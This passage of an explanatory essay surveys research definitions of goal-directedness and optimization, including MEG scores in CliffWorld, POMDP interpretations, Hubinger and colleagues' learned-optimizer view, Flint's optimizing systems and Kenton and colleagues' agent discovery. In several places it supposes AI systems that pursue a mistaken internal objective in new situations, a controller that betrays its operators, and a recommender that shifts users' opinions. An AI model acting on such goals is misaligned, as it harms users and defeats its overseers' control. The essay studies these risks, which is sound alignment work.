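MEG ranges from 0, for a system that acts completely at random, to the sum of ln |A| over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best or the only worst one for U. This maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a high score in a long task may reflect the task's length. MEG is also 0 for any U that the system can't influence. For example, if the mouse can't affect the weather, every policy yields the same utility from sunshine. The least assuming prediction of the mouse's behavior is then a coin toss, so treating sunshine as its goal doesn't help predict what it does.

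If the goal is unknown, one can search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. This brings back the problem of the trivial goal, but leaving actions out of the utility function helps. For example, a mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but finds the cheese only half the time. No utility function that depends only on getting the cheese predicts the mouse's behavior better than a coin toss, so its MEG for the cheese is 0. A utility function that rewarded turning left would give it the full 0.69.

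Goals about places can fail to fit the cart's behavior. Suppose the cart circles clockwise forever through b2, b3, c3 and c2. From b2 it goes to b3 rather than c2, so b3 would have to be the better square. But from c3 it goes to c2 rather than b3, so c2 would have to be better than b3. No fixed scoring of the squares makes this circle the only best policy, but a reward for the moves themselves would easily do so.

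This protection depends on the choice of variables. If the mouse's utility function may depend on which side it ends up on, "wants to be on the left" scores 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score toward its own actions. If a system's goal involves something nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. They therefore describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that any such measure is objective.

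### Tests on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind pushes it one extra square upward with probability 0.3. It receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers mixed random moves into an optimal policy. MEG for the environment's own reward was 2.4 nats with 10% random moves, 0.5 with 40%, and almost nothing with 60%. They also used a small neural network to find the scoring of squares that best fitted the behavior. MEG for these fitted goals was 26.1, 6.2 and 1.0 nats at the same three levels.

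The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the policy with 10% random moves still chose the best action for the environment's reward most of the time. One likely reason is that MEG models behavior with policies of the form π_β, which make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas these policies made mistakes just as often next to the cliff. Another is that the fitting had a lot of freedom and MEG doesn't penalize complexity. Either way, a low score for a particular goal may mean only that the system's mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

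In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four. MEG for the true reward was 37.8 with one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the region grew. More policies do well when the target is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. MEG for the fitted goals stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. With one square, the fitted goal scored lower than the true one, which shows that the fitting doesn't always find the best goal and gives only a lower bound on that goal's MEG.

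The paper explains that fitted goals did so well with larger regions because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so "reach those squares" predicts its moves better than "reach any square in the region". But the policy was optimal for the whole region. If someone walled off the nearest squares, an agent that planned for the whole region would go to the others, and anyone relying on the better-scoring goal would not expect that.

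MEG measures predictions only in the situations that the policy normally encounters, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. In training, the cart's table, rule and planner make the same moves, so all three get the same score for any given goal, and the score can't be used to predict which of them will find its way around a wall. The agents-and-devices measure has the same limitation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG again after changing the environment, to separate true goals from ones that merely coincided with them in training. They also hope to use utility functions that depend on a network's activations.

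Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behavior is not enough. The calculation may be intractable for large problems. For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures goal-directedness by comparing a model's performance on a task with what its abilities would allow.

### Consistency instead of prediction

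Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices, rather than which description predicts better. They suppose that we already know how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which rewards depend on a hidden state and the agent gets only indirect evidence about that state. To interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, an observer assigns each of the machine's internal states a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. For the interpretation to hold, each new belief must follow by Bayes' rule from the previous belief and the input, and each output must be the best action given the current belief.

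Their example builds on a problem that Sondik published in 1978. The machine stores one number m between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula updates m after each input. For example, if m is 0.5, the machine outputs 2, and if input 1 then arrives, m becomes 0.648. Bayes' rule gives the same update if m is the probability that the hidden state in Sondik's problem is 1. When m is 0.5, the hidden state after action 2 will be 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the hidden state is then 1 and 0.4 otherwise, so the new probability is (0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648. The best action in Sondik's problem changes at the machine's threshold of 0.1188.

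Someone who knows the formulas can already predict this machine perfectly, so interpreting m as a belief doesn't make predictions more accurate. It does explain why the formulas have the form they do. The belief also doesn't have to be true. The interpretation would still be consistent if the machine's inputs came from coin flips, because consistency depends only on the machine itself.

Many systems pass tests of this kind. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider any system that keeps conditions within a range an observer regards as good, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 °C. They prove that the observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial. They use a simpler kind of belief than probabilities and stress that the observer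 supplies both the goal and the beliefs.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's behavior and find that every system can be interpreted as pursuing a goal. Their observer imagines an environment that may give a "success" signal, which the system can't see. An interpretation is permissible if no other policy would make at least one success more likely. If the signal never comes under any policy, all policies are equally good, so every system has at least this trivial interpretation.

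Requiring the policy to be the only best one doesn't help much. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is the only best one for some imagined environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to "doom", a condition where success is impossible. Doom plays the same role as the reward of −1 for every other action. A random policy can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of other policies, and at least one of those does as well as the mixture.

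Requiring beliefs to change rationally over time doesn't rule out more interpretations. The paper shows that if an interpretation is permissible now, an updated version of it is permissible after the next input. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as though it hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has just succeeded and entered a place where action A would bring another success, and a 10% chance that it has failed and entered a place where only action B would work. If it can't tell which has happened, it should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has failed.

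McGregor and colleagues see these results as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because behavior that is optimal for some goal has no distinguishing feature that an observer could test for. The challenge is fair if a measure allows any goal, but it is much weaker if the measure allows only the four balloons as goals, or if it penalizes longer goals, since a goal built around "doom" has to specify the whole policy. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal would ever be a useful explanation. They acknowledge that their framework can't rank interpretations, and they suspect that a ranking might come from limits on an agent's memory and other resources.

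The observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so the interpretation cannot help the observer predict what a network will do in new situations.

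## The view that an optimizer must search internally

The cart's planner, table and rule can't be told apart by their behavior in training. On the search view, the difference lies inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, and an image classifier generally doesn't either, however well it works.

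### The parts of a search

A search of this kind needs a generator that produces candidates, an evaluator that scores them against the objective, and a selector that chooses by the score. Suppose the cart is on a3, the charger is on e3 and a wall fills c3. Eight routes tie for the shortest at six moves each, four passing above the wall through c4 and four below it through c2. The planner generates routes, counts their moves, keeps the shortest and breaks the tie by going up.

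To show that a network contains a generator, an experimenter would have to find activations that encode routes the cart doesn't take. A probe that could read off a lower route while the cart drove along an upper one would be initial evidence. To find the evaluator, the experimenter could put a second wall on c2. The best route below the walls would then take eight moves, so some number attached to the lower routes should change from six to eight, even though the cart still goes up. To find the selector, the experimenter could remove the second wall and overwrite the scores so that every route through c4 counts as one move longer. The cart should then go down. These tests would fail on the rule network, which has no alternative routes to score.

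It also matters whether the selector picks high or low scores. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan describes a badly written maze program. Its "my_utility" variable favors long paths, but its "my_maximizer" function minimizes, so the program takes the shortest path. Hubinger replies that the program's internal objective is the negative of what the names suggest. Someone who found the evaluator and assumed that the program picks high scores would wrongly predict that it takes the longest path.

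Many networks output one number for each available action and take the action with the highest number. In a loose sense, this is already a search over a few candidates, and even a lookup table of stored moves could count as an optimizer. One can reply that the table's numbers only encode a stored move and don't measure progress toward anything. But some networks learn to predict the total reward to expect from each action, and it is much less clear whether those count as optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

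Real networks may not keep the parts separate, either. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, considers transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Within a single pass, information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, so no layer can use its own output. A network that scored candidates several times would therefore need a separately learned copy of the evaluator for each round. The candidates also don't have to be complete solutions. A chess player may look through the threats on the board, which any good plan has to deal with, without ever listing whole plans. So an experimenter who finds no encoded plans has ruled out only one form of search.

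### When the internal and behavioral objectives differ

Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioral objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's observed actions. The internal objective is the score that the evaluator uses.

Some systems have only a behavioral objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP is OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. They behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guesses that they consisted largely of heuristics, did little search, and had no coherent internal objective. If so, describing them as trying to win would predict their play well in ordinary games, but only because training had selected heuristics that win those games.

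Other systems search for one thing but appear to pursue another, such as the planner whose map has left and right swapped. An observer who inferred its goal from its driving would conclude that it avoids the charger. If someone then corrected the map, the observer would use this behavioral objective to predict that the cart keeps away, whereas someone who knew the internal objective would predict that it drives to the charger.

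### Why search should carry over to new situations

The best reason to define an optimizer by internal search is that a network that searches may stay competent in situations it never trained on, and would use that competence to pursue whatever its evaluator scores highly, even if the evaluator scores the wrong thing. A stored move or heuristic works in a new situation only if it happens to fit, whereas a search looks for an action suited to that situation. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimizer to keep pursuing its internal objective in a new setting because it computes its actions from that objective.

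Hubinger illustrates this on AXRP with a network trained on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end. The tester then puts it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might get lost, skillfully reach the end, or just as skillfully reach the arrow. Its training record is the same in all three cases. Hubinger argues that the outcome depends on which of several equally successful networks training tends to produce, and that this depends on what those networks are like inside. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, one therefore needs to know what an optimizer looks like internally.

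Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that varied environments favor search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching costs f(x) bits. The rest goes into tuning the network's responses, and training has to divide it among all N kinds of situation. Each situation therefore gets

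(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The x isn't divided, because the network can apply its whole search to whatever situation it is in.

This total is largest where f′(x) = N, provided f(x) does not exceed P, so more search is worthwhile in a more varied environment. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best amount of search is 5 bits, which raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, it is 50 bits, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200 kinds, it is best to use all of P for search, which doubles the total from 50 to 100.

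Much of this argument assumes that each response is useful in only one kind of situation. The cart's rule works wherever the charger stands on an open grid, so training would have to produce it only once. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is compact, since a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than the list of turns for one long maze. A training process that favored short programs might then produce a search even if it used only that one maze. A process that penalized running time would instead favor heuristics. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on a later essay about search, doubts that gradient descent favors short programs. He thinks it favors networks with small parameter values, which may not correspond to short programs.

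Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process repeatedly tries options and gets feedback on how good each one is, and only the final output counts. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tends to keep the changes that improve it. In control, a system gets one attempt and every step counts. A heat-seeking missile can't fly several paths and keep the best one, so it must correct its course in flight.

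A selection process is easier to evaluate than a controller, because one can compare its output with an option picked at random. To evaluate a controller such as a guided missile, an observer has to imagine the paths the missile could have taken and decide what counts as unguided flight. The observer may also have to guess its target, since a controller need not represent its target anywhere.

Demski puts several controllers in order, starting with a bottle cap, which has no sensors and can't respond to anything. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target stored in any one place. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably steers by formula. A chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well move by move, and it does this by searching. Only the chess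 program meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but Demski thinks things start to resemble agents earlier in the order. He adds that a powerful controller with no internal search could be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to betray its operators later.

A controller that searches does so in its own model of the world. The planner with the swapped map finds the best route on a map that is wrong, so it is an excellent selector but a very poor controller. Even after finding a network's search and its objective, an experimenter can't predict what the network will bring about without also knowing how good its model is. Demski ends up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analyzing the same system.

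### Computing an answer or recalling one

The table and the rule drive well without searching because the optimization happened earlier, during training. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, builds a distinction on this. Given a situation s and a utility function U, a direct optimizer computes

a = argmax U(s, a),

the action with the highest utility, anew each time. A chess program that builds a tree of possible moves before every move works this way. An amortized optimizer computes

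a = f(s),

where f is a function that training has already fitted to many examples of situations and good answers. Producing the examples and fitting the function is expensive, but each use afterwards is cheap, so the cost is spread over all the uses, as when a business amortizes a machine.

Direct and amortized optimizers should respond differently to extra computation. A direct optimizer that gets more time can search further and may behave very differently than before. Millidge notes that a chess program of this type needs only the rules and enough computing power to play arbitrarily well. For an amortized optimizer, more computation in training only gives a closer fit to the solutions it learned from. Its behavior in new situations depends on how well the fitted function generalizes, and Millidge expects that behavior to stay close to its earlier behavior.

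Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, for example, starts its search from moves and position estimates that trained networks provide. In Millidge's terms, the question about learned optimizers is whether training an amortized function can produce a direct optimizer inside it. He thought this would be difficult within one pass of a typical network, which has a fixed number of steps. But a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back in later passes. The answer to whether it searches may therefore differ between a single pass and the model together with its notes.

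### Can the search take a new target?

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) complains that people picture search as listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store when time is short and stores are everywhere instead looks for a gap in their calendar, then chooses whichever store is nearby. Route-finding algorithms likewise plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by working out routes to places in between, rather than by listing complete routes.

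Wentworth instead defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. It must also be retargetable, meaning that it plans equally well when given a different goal. He expects training to favor this kind of search because it can call itself on parts of a problem. For example, a program that can plan a route between any two cities can plan a route to Sacramento first, then another from Sacramento to the final destination.

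His companion essay, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using this to make AI systems safe. Researchers would find where a network's search takes in its target and replace that target with one they choose. If the proposal is right, the network should then pursue the new target as skillfully as it pursued the old one, which an experimenter could check.

The cart's rule shows a weakness in the test. On an open grid, if an experimenter overwrites the charger's position, the rule will drive the cart to the new square by a shortest route. It works for any of 25 goals without comparing anything. Oliver Sourbut makes a similar objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay. A standard formula finds the line that best fits any set of points by inverting a matrix, so it also takes in a problem and returns the best answer. Sourbut wouldn't call this a search unless something evaluates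 a proposal and could reject it, even if there is only one proposal. Wentworth could answer that the range of goals is too narrow, and the rule does fail once the range includes grids with walls. But then the result depends on which problems the tester includes.

### People, who seldom search

Hubinger and colleagues offer people as an example of learned optimizers, since evolution produced brains that plan. But much of what people do doesn't fit the definition. Filan points out that he jumps at a loud noise by instinct, and that he was asking Hubinger questions because they had scheduled an interview. No one can point to a part of the brain that explicitly represents an objective, either. The definition therefore seems too narrow, since it excludes its own leading example.

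Hubinger replies that comparing all the options before every movement would take far too much computation. He says people mostly act on heuristics and sometimes use search to change them. He counts people as learned optimizers, though not central examples. Millidge similarly says that people respond from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and they have the energy. This is a fair defense of the claim that people search. It gives less support to the claim that they have an explicit objective, because Hubinger says that people select strategies by some criteria but can't say what those criteria are.

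If networks, like people, use heuristics on familiar problems and search only when a problem gets hard, an experimenter who examines a network only on familiar inputs may find the heuristics and miss the search.

Filan also asks what happens when someone plans to play a game of Go and then plans moves within the game. Hubinger answers that this is a single optimizer using the same machinery for different things at different times. If so, finding the search and reading off its current target predicts behavior only until that target changes. Predicting behavior beyond that point requires knowing what sets the targets. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* raises the same problem, and Wentworth replies that researchers should retarget only the outermost search, which sets subgoals for the rest.

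### Wrong goals without search

Suppose a network trained in the maze with red doors contains only a rule to step toward the nearest red object, or follow the wall if none is in sight. In a maze with blue doors, it will walk past the doors and find red objects quite reliably. It has no internal objective, so it isn't an optimizer by the definition, but it goes wrong in much the way that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

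Hubinger accepts on AXRP that the definition doesn't cover every model people should be concerned about. The distinction is still useful for prediction. Someone who knows the rule can foresee that the network will get stuck when it sees a red object but must first walk away from it to get around a wall, which the description "it wants red things" wouldn't reveal. However, a large collection of heuristics could handle that case and thousands of others, so the absence of search is a poor reason to expect a network to fail harmlessly. How often trained networks learn wrong goals is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

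### How much search is enough?

Search may account for only part of a network's optimization. *Searching for Search* counts narrowing 2^N candidates to one as N bits of optimization and examines where those bits come from. Suppose a network proposes eight of about a million possible plans (2²⁰) and takes the best. Choosing among the eight accounts for 3 of the 20 bits. The other 17 come from proposing those eight rather than others, which the network may have done entirely with heuristics.

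This matters for retargeting a network to a new goal. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argues that a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans with only 10¹⁵ operations, so it must rule out most plans by never generating them. If a network generates eight plans and an experimenter changes only its evaluator, it will pick the best of eight plans generated for the old goal. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move leads to a win. Someone could tell it to maximize its number of pawns instead, but those heuristics would no longer help, and its stored endgame results would be useless.

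Wentworth replies that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance, which ignores a maze's walls, is a useful guide to reaching the exit or any other point in the maze. He is right about mazes, and the commenter seems right about Stockfish. To find out whether a trained network is more like a maze solver or Stockfish, an experimenter would have to change its target and measure how much skill it loses.

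No one has also settled how much of a network can change before the result is a new network rather than the old one with a new target. One reasonable test is to compare the size of the change with the number of bits needed to specify the new goal. Naming one of 25 squares takes less than 5 bits. The planner that always heads for e3 needs only that much change to head for a5 instead, but sending the table to a5 means changing nearly every move it stores, which amounts to writing a new table. Stockfish falls in between, since a new scoring rule would fit in a line or two, but someone would have to develop new heuristics before it played well by that rule.

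## The view that an optimizer is what reaches its target despite changes

A guided missile that steers by formula doesn't search, but if the wind pushes it aside, it turns back toward its target. On the robustness view, this ability to correct makes something an optimizer. Testing for it requires changing something and observing the result. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers disturbances to a system while it runs. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, consider changes in the effects of a system's actions.

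### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even when disturbed along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of x = 1 and repeatedly moves x a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest at √2. Each new guess is x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2), so 1 becomes 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the program continues down to √2. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed its data mid-run. Some starting guesses fail, although Flint says that any will do. The program reaches √2 from guesses between 0 and about 15.9, but from −1 it settles on −√2, and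 beyond about 22.4 the guesses grow without limit.

The definition also covers physical systems. A building site with its builders qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A ball in a valley also qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

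Flint compares optimizing systems by three features. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A barrier across the valley stops the ball, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The robot is fragile in ways the ball isn't, though, since cutting one wire can disable it. Duality is how clearly one can separate the thing that does the optimizing from the thing it optimizes. The two are easy to separate when a robot moves a ball. A tree cut off at the base grows back toward its full size, but no one part of it does the optimizing. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball uphill, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

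One objection from physics is that the disorder of a closed system doesn't decrease, so it seems that no closed system could go from many possible states to a few. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* answers that an agent can bring order to one part of the world by, for example, releasing waste heat into the rest. The target therefore has to concern only part of the system, such as the position of the ball.

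### Bottle caps and livers

Hubinger and colleagues take their bottle cap example from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits Demski with the idea. Filan was criticizing definitions that count a system as optimizing a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap qualifies because it keeps far more water in a bottle than no cap would, but Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed. He admits that this example isn't very compelling, because "a rigid object of this shape" is also the simpler description. His other example is his liver, which has no such simple description. He would earn nothing without his liver, but it seems wrong to say that it is optimizing his bank balance.

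Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He replies to the liver example that a person earning money is part of an optimizing system and needs a liver, but that there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing. This avoids having to call the liver an optimizer, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which networks in a large piece of software to worry about.

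*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, describes the opposite case. Filan is playing Go and trying to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him without his knowledge, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so the definitions he criticizes imply that he isn't optimizing for a win. He thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is.

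A commenter on Filan's first essay imagines a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. In a refrigerator it would look like any other cap until someone tried to take it off. The example supports the robustness view, but it also shows a practical drawback, which is that the test requires running the system and disturbing it. Filan wants a definition that someone could check by reading a program's code, because one reason to identify optimizers is to avoid running them.

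The result also depends on which disturbances the tester tries. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes Flint's idea precise for Conway's grid. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if the grid eventually reaches the target when the pattern starts in any of those contexts. An eater qualifies because it clears away the gliders that head toward it. The essay originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because small groups of stray cells die out on it. It later retracted this because the same disturbance leaves every finite pattern intact, so every finite pattern would qualify. The essay also has no settled way to measure the size of a target or a set of contexts, which makes it hard to compare the robustness of different systems.

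### Changing what actions lead to

A reviewer of Flint's essay objects that it leaves out learning. Runaway global warming fits the definition, since it pushes temperatures up despite disturbances, but it is a very different risk from AI. The reviewer thinks an agent must be able to steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Kenton and colleagues come closer to this by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Kenton and colleagues argue that the agents-and-devices measure could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the measure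 is based only on what a system actually does.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse chooses a direction, D, which affects its position, X. Its position determines whether it gets the cheese, U. D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for X is the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse goes the way it chose rather than slipping the other way. The mechanism for U is the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for D is the mouse's policy.

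If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Changing q to 0.1 swaps these numbers, so the mouse should switch to the left. Changing p to 0.25 also swaps them. The mouse now usually slips, so it should head left to end up on the right. Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse can learn about such changes, for instance because they stay in place over many trials. Moving the cheese on a single trial without warning changes only an object-level variable, and the mouse can't adapt.

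To discover agents, an experimenter starts by finding out which variables affect which. For each ordered pair of variables (W, V), they hold all the others fixed, change W, and draw an arrow from W to V if V responds. With three object-level and three mechanism variables, there are 30 pairs to test. In the mouse's case, the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese will both have arrows to the mouse's policy.

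The experimenter then has to find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, and the mouse's policy still depends on how the cheese is distributed. That dependence disappears only if the mouse's choices stop affecting its position. The procedure therefore labels the cheese, U, a utility and the mouse's choice, D, a decision.

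Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the correct answer under strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. An experimenter who tried only small changes could easily miss the mouse's agency. With q at 0.6, going right is still the better choice (0.55 against 0.45), so the mouse would behave as before. The procedure also merges agents that share a utility, such as a person and a robot built to assist them.

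### Do frozen weights count?

A network's weights usually stay frozen after training, but this makes little difference to whether it fits Flint's definition. If someone lifts the cart off the grid during a drive and puts it down on any square, its table of moves will still take it to e3. So the table, the cart and the grid together form an optimizing system whose target is e3, wherever the charger is. The system is not very robust, because changing one of the stored moves could leave the cart stuck. Gradient descent would have corrected that change during training, but nothing corrects it afterwards.

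Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt when its actions have new effects. They compare it to a thermostat, which would make a cold room colder if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, as does a policy together with its training.

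If someone swaps the cart's left and right controls, then from 20 of the 24 starting squares the table, the rule and the planner all drive the cart to the left edge and keep pushing. Retraining could fix all three. If retraining counts as adapting, each is part of an agent. If it doesn't, none of them adapts to the swap, and the planner and the table are classified the same way in both cases.

A wall also changes what the cart's actions lead to, and here the planner does better, because the wall is on its map. Whether it has adapted depends on what one means by its policy. If the policy is a rule from all the network's inputs to a move, only the input has changed. But if it is a rule from the cart's square to a move, with the map held fixed, the planner has switched to a new policy and the table hasn't. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point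 about policies in general. A policy looks adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if one considers that the same input always produces the same output. Defining the policy with the map held fixed seems better here, because it distinguishes two networks that behave differently.

A network that can remember earlier events in a run may even learn what its actions do. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents trained to imitate an expert in an environment with five variables. The causal links between the variables changed in every episode, so an agent had to discover them before it could use them to raise the value of a given variable. In both training and evaluation, the agents' choices were closer to the best strategy than to any of four baselines. A network trained to drive carts with varying controls could presumably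 learn to detect swapped controls in a similar way, even while its weights are frozen.

| Network | Cart moved during a drive | Wall on c3 | Left and right swapped, weights frozen | Left and right swapped, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | arrives | stuck from 2 of 23 squares | stuck from 20 of 24 squares | arrives |
| Rule | arrives | stuck from 2 of 23 squares | stuck from 20 of 24 squares | arrives |
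| Planner | arrives | arrives | stuck from 20 of 24 squares | arrives |
| Planner that learns its controls while driving | arrives | arrives | arrives | arrives |

Only adaptation within a run matters for predicting what a released network will do next. Someone who called the table an agent because retraining would have changed it might wrongly expect it to cope with swapped controls. Retraining does matter, though, when developers keep updating a system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Everitt, one of those colleagues, had earlier proposed this design with others so that the recommender would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the model is trained on past clicks, a change in how content influences people will change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole adapts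 to its influence on people even if each version is frozen.

Adapting well to many changes also takes knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a decision-maker with an optimal policy for each of a wide range of changes to its environment. It proves that, in almost all environments that meet its conditions, one could work out from those policies alone how everything that affects the utility is causally connected. A network that adapted this well within a run would therefore have to contain that information already or acquire it during the run. If the policies came from retraining, the training process might have acquired it instead. The theorem doesn't show that anything uses the information to search.

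### Boundaries, variables and degrees

Kenton and colleagues complain that Flint doesn't say which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. Their own procedure identifies decisions, but only among the variables the experimenter chooses to include. They illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer a decision, while leaving out correctness makes it the utility. They consider all three results reasonable in context, and advise choosing variables that matter to the question and that the experimenter can measure and change.

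In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a blog post about the paper, a coauthor expects that merging variables won't hide whether there is any agency, but has no results to show this. Merging can, however, change the number of agents the procedure finds. In a common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" network picks actions and a "critic" network predicts their rewards. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of this system and one in a coarser model.

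Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency depends on choices like these, including where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. One could include all of a network's layers in the agent, or count the early layers as part of the environment. They suggest that one might choose between such descriptions by how well they predict or explain, which is similar to Dennett's criterion. The choice is less arbitrary when someone has a particular prediction to make. For example, someone who plans to use the cart in a building where people move the walls has a good reason to test it with the walls in different places.

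The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a system that adapts to one change counts as an agent just as much as one that adapts to thousands. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of change it can handle. A person who feels cold adapts quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur.

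Differences in speed also help with cases like a spinal reflex, which a commenter on *Discovering agents* raised. An author of the paper replied that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The author contrasted this with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but called these thoughts half-developed. By that distinction, the cart's table only inherits agency from training, while a network that works out its controls as it drives has at least some of its own.

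## The view that goals are read into a set of heuristics

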